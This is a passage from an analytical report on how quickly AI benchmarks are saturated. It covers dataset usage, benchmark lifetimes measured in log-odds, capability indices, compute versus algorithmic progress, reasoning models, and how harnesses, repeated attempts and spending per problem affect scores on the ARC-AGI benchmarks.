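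Use was very uneven. Among language datasets that first had results in 2018, the top 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and the figure for vision was 21%. Across all years, the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets accounted for half the use. Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with 20%. Popular datasets also covered more kinds of task. Starting out as part of a competition made no clear difference. With only 40 datasets, these comparisons are suggestive at best, and a famous institution may attract users regardless of the quality of its dataset.

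Papers With Code also had large gaps. To estimate their size, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen (3.8%) contained a new best score, which suggests about 291 such papers in total. The repository had results from 95, or roughly a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Missing results make steady growth look like a burst if they fall in the middle of a curve, or like an early plateau if they fall at the end.

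### An 80% threshold for current models

Deveci and Ataman (2025) looked at more recent models in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*. They listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in their announcements up to August 2025, and counted a benchmark as solved if a model from any of these companies had scored at least 80%. Models had solved 27 of the 52. Most of the solved benchmarks tested mathematics, general knowledge, common sense or reading. Benchmarks for coding and for skills such as tool use were mostly unsolved.

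Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. The other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both test video understanding. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had already passed the threshold on "nearly all" benchmarks from before 2025.

Their own numbers do not support "nearly all". The percentages imply that 15 of the unsolved benchmarks were from 2025 and ten were older. If all 27 solved benchmarks were also older, then 27 of the 37 older benchmarks, or 73%, had been solved. If some of the solved ones were from 2025, the share is lower.

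The survey's age pattern also fits benchmark lifetimes of one to two years quite well, but it cannot show whether lifetimes have become shorter. A benchmark from 2025 had been available for at most eight months when Deveci and Ataman collected their data. If every benchmark took exactly two years to reach 80%, they would have found all the 2024 and 2025 benchmarks unsolved and nearly all the older ones solved, which is close to what they found.

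Their sample also leaves out many hard benchmarks that the three companies did not report. Deveci and Ataman noticed that a company tends to stop reporting a benchmark once its models do well on it, and may replace it with a harder version, which can end the benchmark's record early. Stanford HAI gives a best score of 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, which is within six points of the human score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Because these scores come from different versions of the test, nobody can put them on one curve to find when models solved OSWorld.

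### Are lifetimes still shrinking?

Benchmark lifetimes clearly fell between the 1990s and 2018, but the table shows no obvious trend since then. Models took about a year to pass people on GLUE and on GPQA Diamond, about 20 months to do so on SuperGLUE, and 14 months to saturate FrontierMath Tier 4. They had not solved Humanity's Last Exam after 20 months. ARC-AGI-3 might turn out to be the shortest-lived, but a single benchmark would not establish a trend. Akhtar and colleagues likewise found only a weak relationship between saturation and age.

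Benchmark lifetimes could stay stable even if AI progress were speeding up, because benchmark makers keep choosing harder problems. A year spent on graduate-level science questions probably represents more progress than a year spent on GLUE.

There are also several reasons not to trust a trend in lifetimes, whether upward or downward. One is that an average lifetime can include only the benchmarks that have been solved. Suppose that half of the benchmarks launched each year take one year to solve and the other half take five. By the end of 2026, systems will have solved all the benchmarks from 2018, with an average lifetime of three years, but only the easier half of those from 2024, with an average lifetime of one year. A chart of solved benchmarks by launch year would show lifetimes falling by two-thirds, even though the true average is still three years.

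Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They count these patients as having survived at least until that date, instead of leaving them out. A study of benchmarks would similarly record Humanity's Last Exam as having lasted at least 20 months. A simpler method is to compare the share of benchmarks solved within, say, two years of launch across launch years, using only years at least two years in the past. Either method needs a list of benchmarks compiled at launch, before anyone knew what would happen to them.

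The usual charts start from famous benchmarks instead, which probably exaggerates the decline in lifetimes. People still remember MNIST partly because it stayed in use for so long, while a test from 1998 that was solved in a year would be hard to find today. Recent benchmarks, however, attract attention when they are solved very quickly. The charts therefore over-represent long lifetimes among old benchmarks and short lifetimes among new ones. They also omit benchmarks that nobody works on, and the results of Ott and colleagues suggest there are many of these.

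How long a benchmark lasts also depends on what counts as solving it. ImageNet's human baseline is a score that a system can beat, whereas ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that two to ten members of the public tried each task, and that each task included in the test was solved by at least two of them. An average participant may have scored much lower. If "solved" means matching that 100%, ARC-AGI-2 was still unsolved in November 2026, when the best score was 95.8%. By the 80% threshold, models had solved it by June.

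Published scores sometimes change. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78%. If the threshold for solving a benchmark is 80%, Fable 5.1 would count as having solved FrontierMath at the original score but not at the corrected one.

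### Comparing speeds in log-odds

Benchmarks also start from very different scores, so their lifetimes cover different amounts of improvement. GPQA Diamond started at 39% and ARC-AGI-2 at around 3%. Percentage points are a poor way to correct for this, because a nine-point gain from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of a system's errors, while one from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them.

Log-odds are a common alternative. For a score $p$, written as a fraction,

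$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, with the same values below zero for 10% and 1%. A gain of 0.7 means that the ratio of right to wrong answers has doubled, whatever the starting score. For ARC-AGI-2, the rise from 3.0% to 92.5% gives

$$\ln\frac{0.925}{0.075} - \ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} \approx 2.51 + 3.48 \approx 6.0$$

For Humanity's Last Exam, the rise from 13.4% to 61.4% is an increase in log-odds of $0.46 + 1.87 \approx 2.3$. The same calculation works for the other two recent benchmarks.

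| Benchmark | From | To | Months | Gain in log-odds | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | 61.4% | About 20 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | 92.5% | 14 | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% | 14 | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.43% | 62.7% | 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Humanity's Last Exam had the highest starting score of the four benchmarks, but its scores rose most slowly. At the average rate for ARC-AGI-2, models would have gone from 13.4% to 61.4% in five to six months instead of 20. A ceiling below 100% would not explain the difference. If a fifth of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam were faulty and no model could score above 80%, measuring against that ceiling would raise the gain in log-odds from 2.3 to only 2.8.

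The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond are closer than the main table suggests. Rising from 39% to the human baseline of 81.2% on GPQA is a gain of 1.9 in log-odds, but GPQA questions have four answer options, and correcting for guessing raises the gain to 2.6. Models have therefore improved roughly as much on Humanity's Last Exam as they did to "solve" GPQA, but they took longer and started from a lower score.

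Log-odds become unreliable near 0% and 100%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026. These scores differ by a quarter of a percentage point, but by 0.9 in log-odds, as much as 13.4% and 27% do. Near 100%, one more failure among the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 would have reduced the log-odds gain there by about 0.7, and a perfect score would have made it infinite. The figure for ARC-AGI-3 needs the most caution, because its score rewards efficient play and is not simply the share of problems solved. This scoring rule may partly explain why its gain per month is 12 times that of Humanity's Last Exam.

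## General improvement in models

When a company releases a better language model, its scores usually rise on many benchmarks at once, including some that nobody at the company had in mind. This suggests that new benchmarks are solved quickly as a side effect of rapid general improvement in models.

Testing this explanation requires a measure of general capability that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only during the short period when it is neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. Two weak models can both score 0% on FrontierMath even though one is far better than the other, and two strong models can both get nearly everything right on an easy test.

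### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many such short periods into one long scale. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

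The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.2, a model with capability 140 scores 12% and one with capability 160 scores 88%. The formula resembles the ones used in item response theory, a statistical method that estimates both people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from their answers. Ho and colleagues use average scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single questions, because question-level results are often unavailable.

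Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. This is not a serious problem, because two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if enough other models have scores on both of their benchmarks. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. WinoGrande tests common-sense language understanding.

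The capability of the best models rose along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the fit doesn't use release dates. A year's rise is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The choice of benchmarks made little difference to this rate, which had a median of 0.54 over 100 refits with randomly chosen benchmarks left out.

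Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit of the original scale is therefore about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change to the fitting method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index. For example, GPT-4 has 125.8 points in one edition and 126.2 in another.

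### The time from 10% to 90%

The formula also shows how long a benchmark's scores should take to climb. Written in terms of the score $p$, it becomes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is −2.197 at 10% and +2.197 at 90%. To get from one to the other, capability has to rise by $4.39/\alpha_b$. If the best model's capability grows by $g$ points a year, the climb takes

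$$T = \frac{4.39}{\alpha_b \, g}$$

years. Suppose that capability grows by 15 points a year. With a slope of 0.2 the climb takes about 1.5 years, and with a slope of 0.4 about 0.7 years, or nearly nine months. Both slopes are illustrative and do not come from real benchmarks.

This result does not depend on the benchmark's difficulty. Scores on a harder benchmark start to rise later but then rise just as fast. With a slope of 0.2, a benchmark on which the best model scores 1% at publication takes 0.8 years to reach 10%, and then the same 1.5 years as any other benchmark with that slope.

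How quickly benchmark scores rise as models improve depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. If the problems are all about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. Scores on such a benchmark stay near zero and then rise sharply. The jump looks like a breakthrough, though capability may have been rising steadily.

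Mixed difficulty has the opposite effect. Suppose that half of a benchmark's problems have a difficulty of 140 and the other half 160, each half with a slope of 0.4. If the best model's capability rises 15 points a year, the best score climbs to around 50%, stays within five percentage points of that for about seven months, and then climbs again. Getting from 10% to 90% takes 1.8 years, compared with 0.7 years if all the problems were equally difficult. An observer might mistake the flat stretch for a slowdown in AI progress.

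In this framework, the monthly gain in log-odds on a benchmark equals the benchmark's slope times the monthly growth in capability. If capability grows by 15 points a year and nothing else raises scores, we can calculate the slope of each of four recent benchmarks from how fast its scores rose.

| Benchmark | Gain in log-odds per month | Implied slope | 10% to 90% at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
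| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.12 | 0.1 | About 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.43 | 0.34 | About 10 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.47 | 0.38 | About 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 1.5 | 1.2 | About 3 months |

A low slope is plausible for Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions probably vary widely in difficulty. The steep slope for ARC-AGI-3 is harder to believe, because it would mean that the games are almost equally hard for models. The scoring rule and work aimed at the benchmark are at least as likely to have sped up the rise. Scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, since a benchmark that companies worked on intensively would also have a steep slope.

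General capability may not explain why one model outscores another on a benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, but Epoch AI's index puts Opus 5 at 161.6 and the strongest version of GPT-5.6 at 161.1. Each estimate is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so a real difference in general capability could still explain the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but the estimates are too close to show one.

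### What raises capability

Companies improve models by training them with more computation, finding algorithms that make better use of it, and assembling better data. Occasionally they also make more fundamental changes to how models are trained or used.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of computation from the rest. They relate a model's capability to its training compute $F_m$, the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

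$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Here $k$ is the return on extra compute, and $b$ covers everything else, mainly algorithms and data. Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, met this condition and gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Doubling the training compute therefore adds about 0.12 units, or nearly 3 points on the index.

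With this $k$, Ho and colleagues found that $b$ rose by about 0.3 units a year among the leading models. If companies had stopped increasing training compute, capability would still have grown at slightly more than half its actual rate. Equivalently, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

each year. The other 0.25 units would correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

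These figures are very uncertain. The Llama 3.1 models imply that the compute needed falls 20-fold each year, while the two older families imply a four- or five-fold fall. Ho and colleagues do not know why the estimates differ. Their full range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year. Algorithms and data could contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nearly all of the total.

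Comparisons between individual models also point to a large role for better methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about a sixth as many. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless scores about seven points higher on the index. GPT-5 used perhaps three times as much training compute as GPT-4. By the estimate of $k$ above, this should have added 0.19 units, but the actual difference was 1.05. Even if GPT-5 used ten times as much, which is about the top of Epoch AI's range, the extra compute would explain less than 0.4 units of the difference.

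OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training stages and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. OpenAI used a small amount of test text and may not have corrected for changes in how its models split text into units, which weakens the comparison.

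The computing capacity that the AI industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Companies also use this capacity to serve users and run experiments, so the compute used for training runs may not grow at the same rate.

AI systems may now be contributing to the growth as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that AI had made research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Capability would not necessarily grow 1.9 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Globaia relays METR's caveat that its November 2026 assessment requires the public to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

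### Reasoning models

The clearest case of scores rising together on many benchmarks began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that o1 completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks that were supposed to be hard, but not GPQA.

On the index, o1 reached 142.7 points in December 2024. The best model without this kind of reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had reached 135.2 a few days earlier. Epoch AI found that such models were improving by about 6 points a year, so the 7.5-point gap equaled more than a year of their progress. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning, which was still 5 points behind o1.

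The formula shows why such a jump can solve one benchmark but not another. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.4, a gain of 7.5 points raises a score of 20% to 83%. With a slope of 0.2, the same gain raises it only to 53%.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because training compute hardly changed. The reasoning model R1 came out in January 2025, less than a month after V3, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 18% more training compute. The index rose from 133.1 for V3 to 139.7 for R1. R1 also uses more compute on each problem, because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The gain therefore comes from both a new training method and the extra compute per answer.

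After this change, general capability also grew faster. In an analysis of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score on the index. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, about 1.9 times as fast. The 90% interval for this ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1, because only 17 models had set a new best score. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines still beat a single line in 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on the criterion.

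Ho and colleagues found almost the same change with the original scale, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, also in April 2024. However, when they applied their procedure to simulated histories in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

The April 2024 date is also odd, since it is five months before the first reasoning model. This is most likely because the two lines in Epoch AI's analysis have to meet, so they can't show a sudden gain as a jump and the rise has to start earlier.

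Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by also testing separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It compares eight types of curve by how well each predicts later scores from earlier ones. The separate lines predicted best on three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon (how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and problems in the style of school competitions. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upward predicted scores nearly as well, so the data do not show whether the pace changed once or increased gradually.

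More recent scores show no sign of a slowdown. Up to the summer of 2026, reasoning models improved by about 14 points a year. At that rate, scores would have risen from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June to about 168 in early November, when Claude Fable 5.2 in fact set a record of 174, as Bogaart and colleagues report.

If nothing else had changed, faster growth would have meant that scores on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 rose from 10% to 90% in 1.4 years instead of 2.6. Benchmark lifetimes show no such clear drop, perhaps because benchmark makers have chosen harder or more varied problems.

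### Testing the explanation

General improvement explains short benchmark lifetimes only if four things are true:

1. A single number per model predicts most of its benchmark scores.
2. This number has been rising quickly.
3. New benchmarks are close enough to what current models can do, and their slopes are steep enough, for this growth to solve them within a year or two.
4. Scores would have risen in much the same way without any training for the benchmarks.

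The evidence that a single number can summarize a model's capability is fairly good. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains on average 81% of the variation between models. Capability estimates also predict METR's time horizons, which were not part of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this doesn't prove that the same number would predict performance in a very different field.

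Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark with images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. Lee gives a more recent example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's overall score is 166 and Claude Fable 5.1's is 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. At 15 points a year, three points equals over two months of progress, so a model's specialities can affect which model solves a benchmark first and when, though they matter much less over two years.

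The capability scale has no natural unit, so judging whether capability has risen quickly requires an outside comparison, such as METR's time horizon. By the relationship Ho and colleagues found, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. Newer models have also lost the lead sooner. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and up to July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months.

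New benchmarks tend to start within reach, because their makers usually pick problems that current models just fail to solve. It can be hard to tell how far out of reach a new benchmark is, because when nearly all models score close to zero, many combinations of difficulty and slope fit the scores equally well. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest in their data in late 2025, and GPT-6 Astra saturated it less than a year later. But not every new benchmark starts within reach. Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI stagnated while scores on other benchmarks rose.

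### Shared ability or shared training

The premise that scores would have risen anyway is the most doubtful. AI laboratories compete on similar tests, so they have similar reasons to train for mathematics, coding and science questions. If they all do, scores on these tests rise together even if the models improve little at other tasks. A single number would then fit the scores just as well, but it would partly measure what the laboratories had trained for.

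Ho and colleagues tested this objection by estimating capability separately from 9 "optimized-for" benchmarks and 10 others. They counted a benchmark as optimized-for if at least one of eight leading AI developers had publicly reported a score on it, and they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were higher by only 0.12 units, or about two months of recent progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37.

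This result is evidence against large, uneven boosts on reported benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. A company can also train for a kind of task without publishing a score on it. The biggest weakness is that the formula can set each benchmark's difficulty freely. If targeted training raised every model's log-odds on a benchmark by the same amount, the fit would assign the benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the models' capability unchanged. The test is therefore least sensitive to the case the objection describes, in which all laboratories train for the same benchmarks.

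Of the four measures Epoch AI compared, only WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration in progress, though its scores kept rising linearly. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The other three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and laboratories have explicitly aimed for improvement. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed a real acceleration. Taken at face value, the results suggest that models improve even on tasks that laboratories do not focus on, but that much of the speed-up since 2024 may be limited to the tasks they target.

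Benchmarks that laboratories have never seen would be a better test. Burnham suggests hiding two very different ones, such as one of routine office work and one of video games, and checking whether scores on both rise at the same time. If capability is general, these scores should rise together and roughly as fast as scores on public benchmarks with similar slopes. If shared training explains most of the pattern, they should fall further behind the public scores with each new model. Burnham notes that this test could fail if a laboratory happened to buy a training environment that closely resembles a hidden benchmark.

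Researchers could also follow a single benchmark as it becomes popular. They would estimate each model's capability from other benchmarks, use that estimate to predict its score on this one, and compare the prediction errors before and after laboratories began to report the benchmark. If general improvement were the only cause of rising scores, the errors would stay centred on zero. If scores began to exceed the predictions soon after laboratories adopted the benchmark, targeted work would be the likely cause, and the size of the excess would measure how much that work had raised scores.

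## Work aimed at a particular benchmark

People can try to raise scores on a published benchmark by training a model on similar problems, or by leaving the model unchanged and building software around it that makes more attempts and spends more on each problem. The ARC-AGI series is the best one for studying such work, because ARC Prize records costs alongside scores and has tested the same model under different conditions.

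### Prizes

ARC Prize runs contests on Kaggle with cash prizes. The 2025 contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. It also received 90 papers, up from 47 the year before. The best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, and nobody won the Grand Prize. ARC-AGI-3 has $2 million in prizes, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The rules are meant to keep entrants from tuning a system to the test. Anyone can practise on 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, but the final contest ranking depends on a different set of 120 private tasks, and entries must run within strict limits on computation. ARC Prize also keeps a leaderboard for commercial models and other systems, scored on a separate set of 120 unpublished tasks that it calls semi-private. Systems get two guesses at each test grid because some tasks are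 ambiguous.

Prize money does not explain why models solved ARC-AGI-2 so quickly. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a small general-purpose model, had scored 33.6% on the semi-private tasks at $0.23 per task. It did better than the best of 15,154 entries built specifically for this test, at almost the same cost per task.

A similar thing happened on a smaller scale in the first round of milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes a winning entry that started from the official template for GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model. The entrant had added a lot to the template, but the top-scoring run had all of the additions switched off. The entrant also found that results on the public games predicted the leaderboard score poorly.

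### Repeated attempts and a judge

Johan Land, an independent researcher, developed the most successful purpose-built system for ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task, the highest score on the leaderboard when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. Land used existing models rather than training one. His system sends each puzzle to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 up to 29 times in total and then chooses among the answers.

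Repeated attempts can help a great deal. If a model solves a puzzle in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 10%, the chance that at least one of 29 independent attempts succeeds is 95%. But attempts by the same model are far from independent, because the model tends to misread a puzzle in the same way each time. On one public puzzle, where the solver has to move coloured particles from the back of a spaceship-like shape to its nose, all 29 attempts failed.

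Land therefore varied how he presented the puzzle to the models. In eight of the attempts the model gets the grids as text, in ten it gets them as a picture, and in eleven it writes a program that turns the input grid into the output grid. He tuned each approach to the benchmark. He tried nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by around 10%. He also distorted the pictures slightly because exact ones worked less well, possibly by leading the models to reason cell by cell instead of looking at shapes. If several early attempts agree, the system skips the more expensive ones.

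The system then has to pick two answers. A program that fails to reproduce the worked examples must be wrong, but one that reproduces them may still implement the wrong rule. Taking the most common answer fails on the hardest puzzles, where most attempts share the same mistake. Land instead gives all the attempts, including their reasoning, to GPT-5.2 in a single prompt and asks for the two best solutions. GPT-5.2 can also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer. Three GPT-5.2 judges do this in parallel, each giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. The system submits the two grids with the most points.

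Most of the gain seems to come from making many varied attempts, although Land presents the judge as the central idea. On the public tasks, the judge solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote did, a difference of about 4 percentage points. On the semi-private tasks, a single run of GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9%, 20 points below the full system, and cost $1.90 per task.

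The full system cost about 20 times as much as that single run, although part of the bill was probably for failed requests. During the run on the public tasks, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed, and Land suspects that the semi-private run had at least as much trouble. The semi-private run also lacked a feature that lets a model test its code as it writes, so a run without these problems might have scored higher and cost less.

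Going from 52.9% to 72.9% is a gain of 0.87 in log-odds. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose by an average of 0.43 a month, so Land's system was about two months ahead of the trend. Land expected better models to narrow the gap, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%.

### One model, two harnesses

On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness has made a bigger difference than Land's whole system did on ARC-AGI-2. The model makes hundreds of moves in an unfamiliar game, so a lot depends on what information it can retain from one move to the next.

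OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, officially scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

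OpenAI's result did not show that Sol was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had just scored 30.2%. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which seem to be easier for it, since with the official harness it scored 13.3% on those games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with the notes-only Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for a full run of the benchmark, rounded to the nearest $1,000.

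| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

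Both headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best of six runs. This matters little for the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are within about three points of each other. With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort. Oddly, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

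Both figures reflect how efficiently Astra played, not just how many games it finished. According to The Decoder, the score for a level is the human number of moves divided by the AI's number, squared and capped at 1. A model that needs 20 moves where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level. The 99.9% therefore means Astra finished nearly everything at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

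The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The fair comparison is therefore between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, although The Next Web points out that many reports compare Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9%. The Provider Adapter shows what a customer can get from Astra with features that any developer can switch on. It is arguably also closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

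The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He admits that allowing these settings makes companies' results less comparable, and asks companies to report their settings and costs clearly.

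This distinction may be hard to maintain as models improve. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. A few months earlier, engineers would have had to build such tools by hand, and the result would have counted as a purpose-built harness.

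### Spending per problem

Land's system and the ARC-AGI-3 runs show why a score is hard to interpret without knowing what it cost to achieve. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2024. Land's system later scored 94.5% on the same benchmark for $11.40 per task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly such prices fall. For each model they took the number of tokens (the units in which companies bill for text) that it used on a benchmark, and multiplied this by the lowest price on the market at the time. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

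$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $t$ is the date in years. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the yearly change in log price for a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ each year. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | 90% interval |
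|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. The figure for SWE-bench Verified comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise. When they kept all models in the sample, prices fell less, by 3.8-fold for GPQA Diamond and 7-fold for AIME. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

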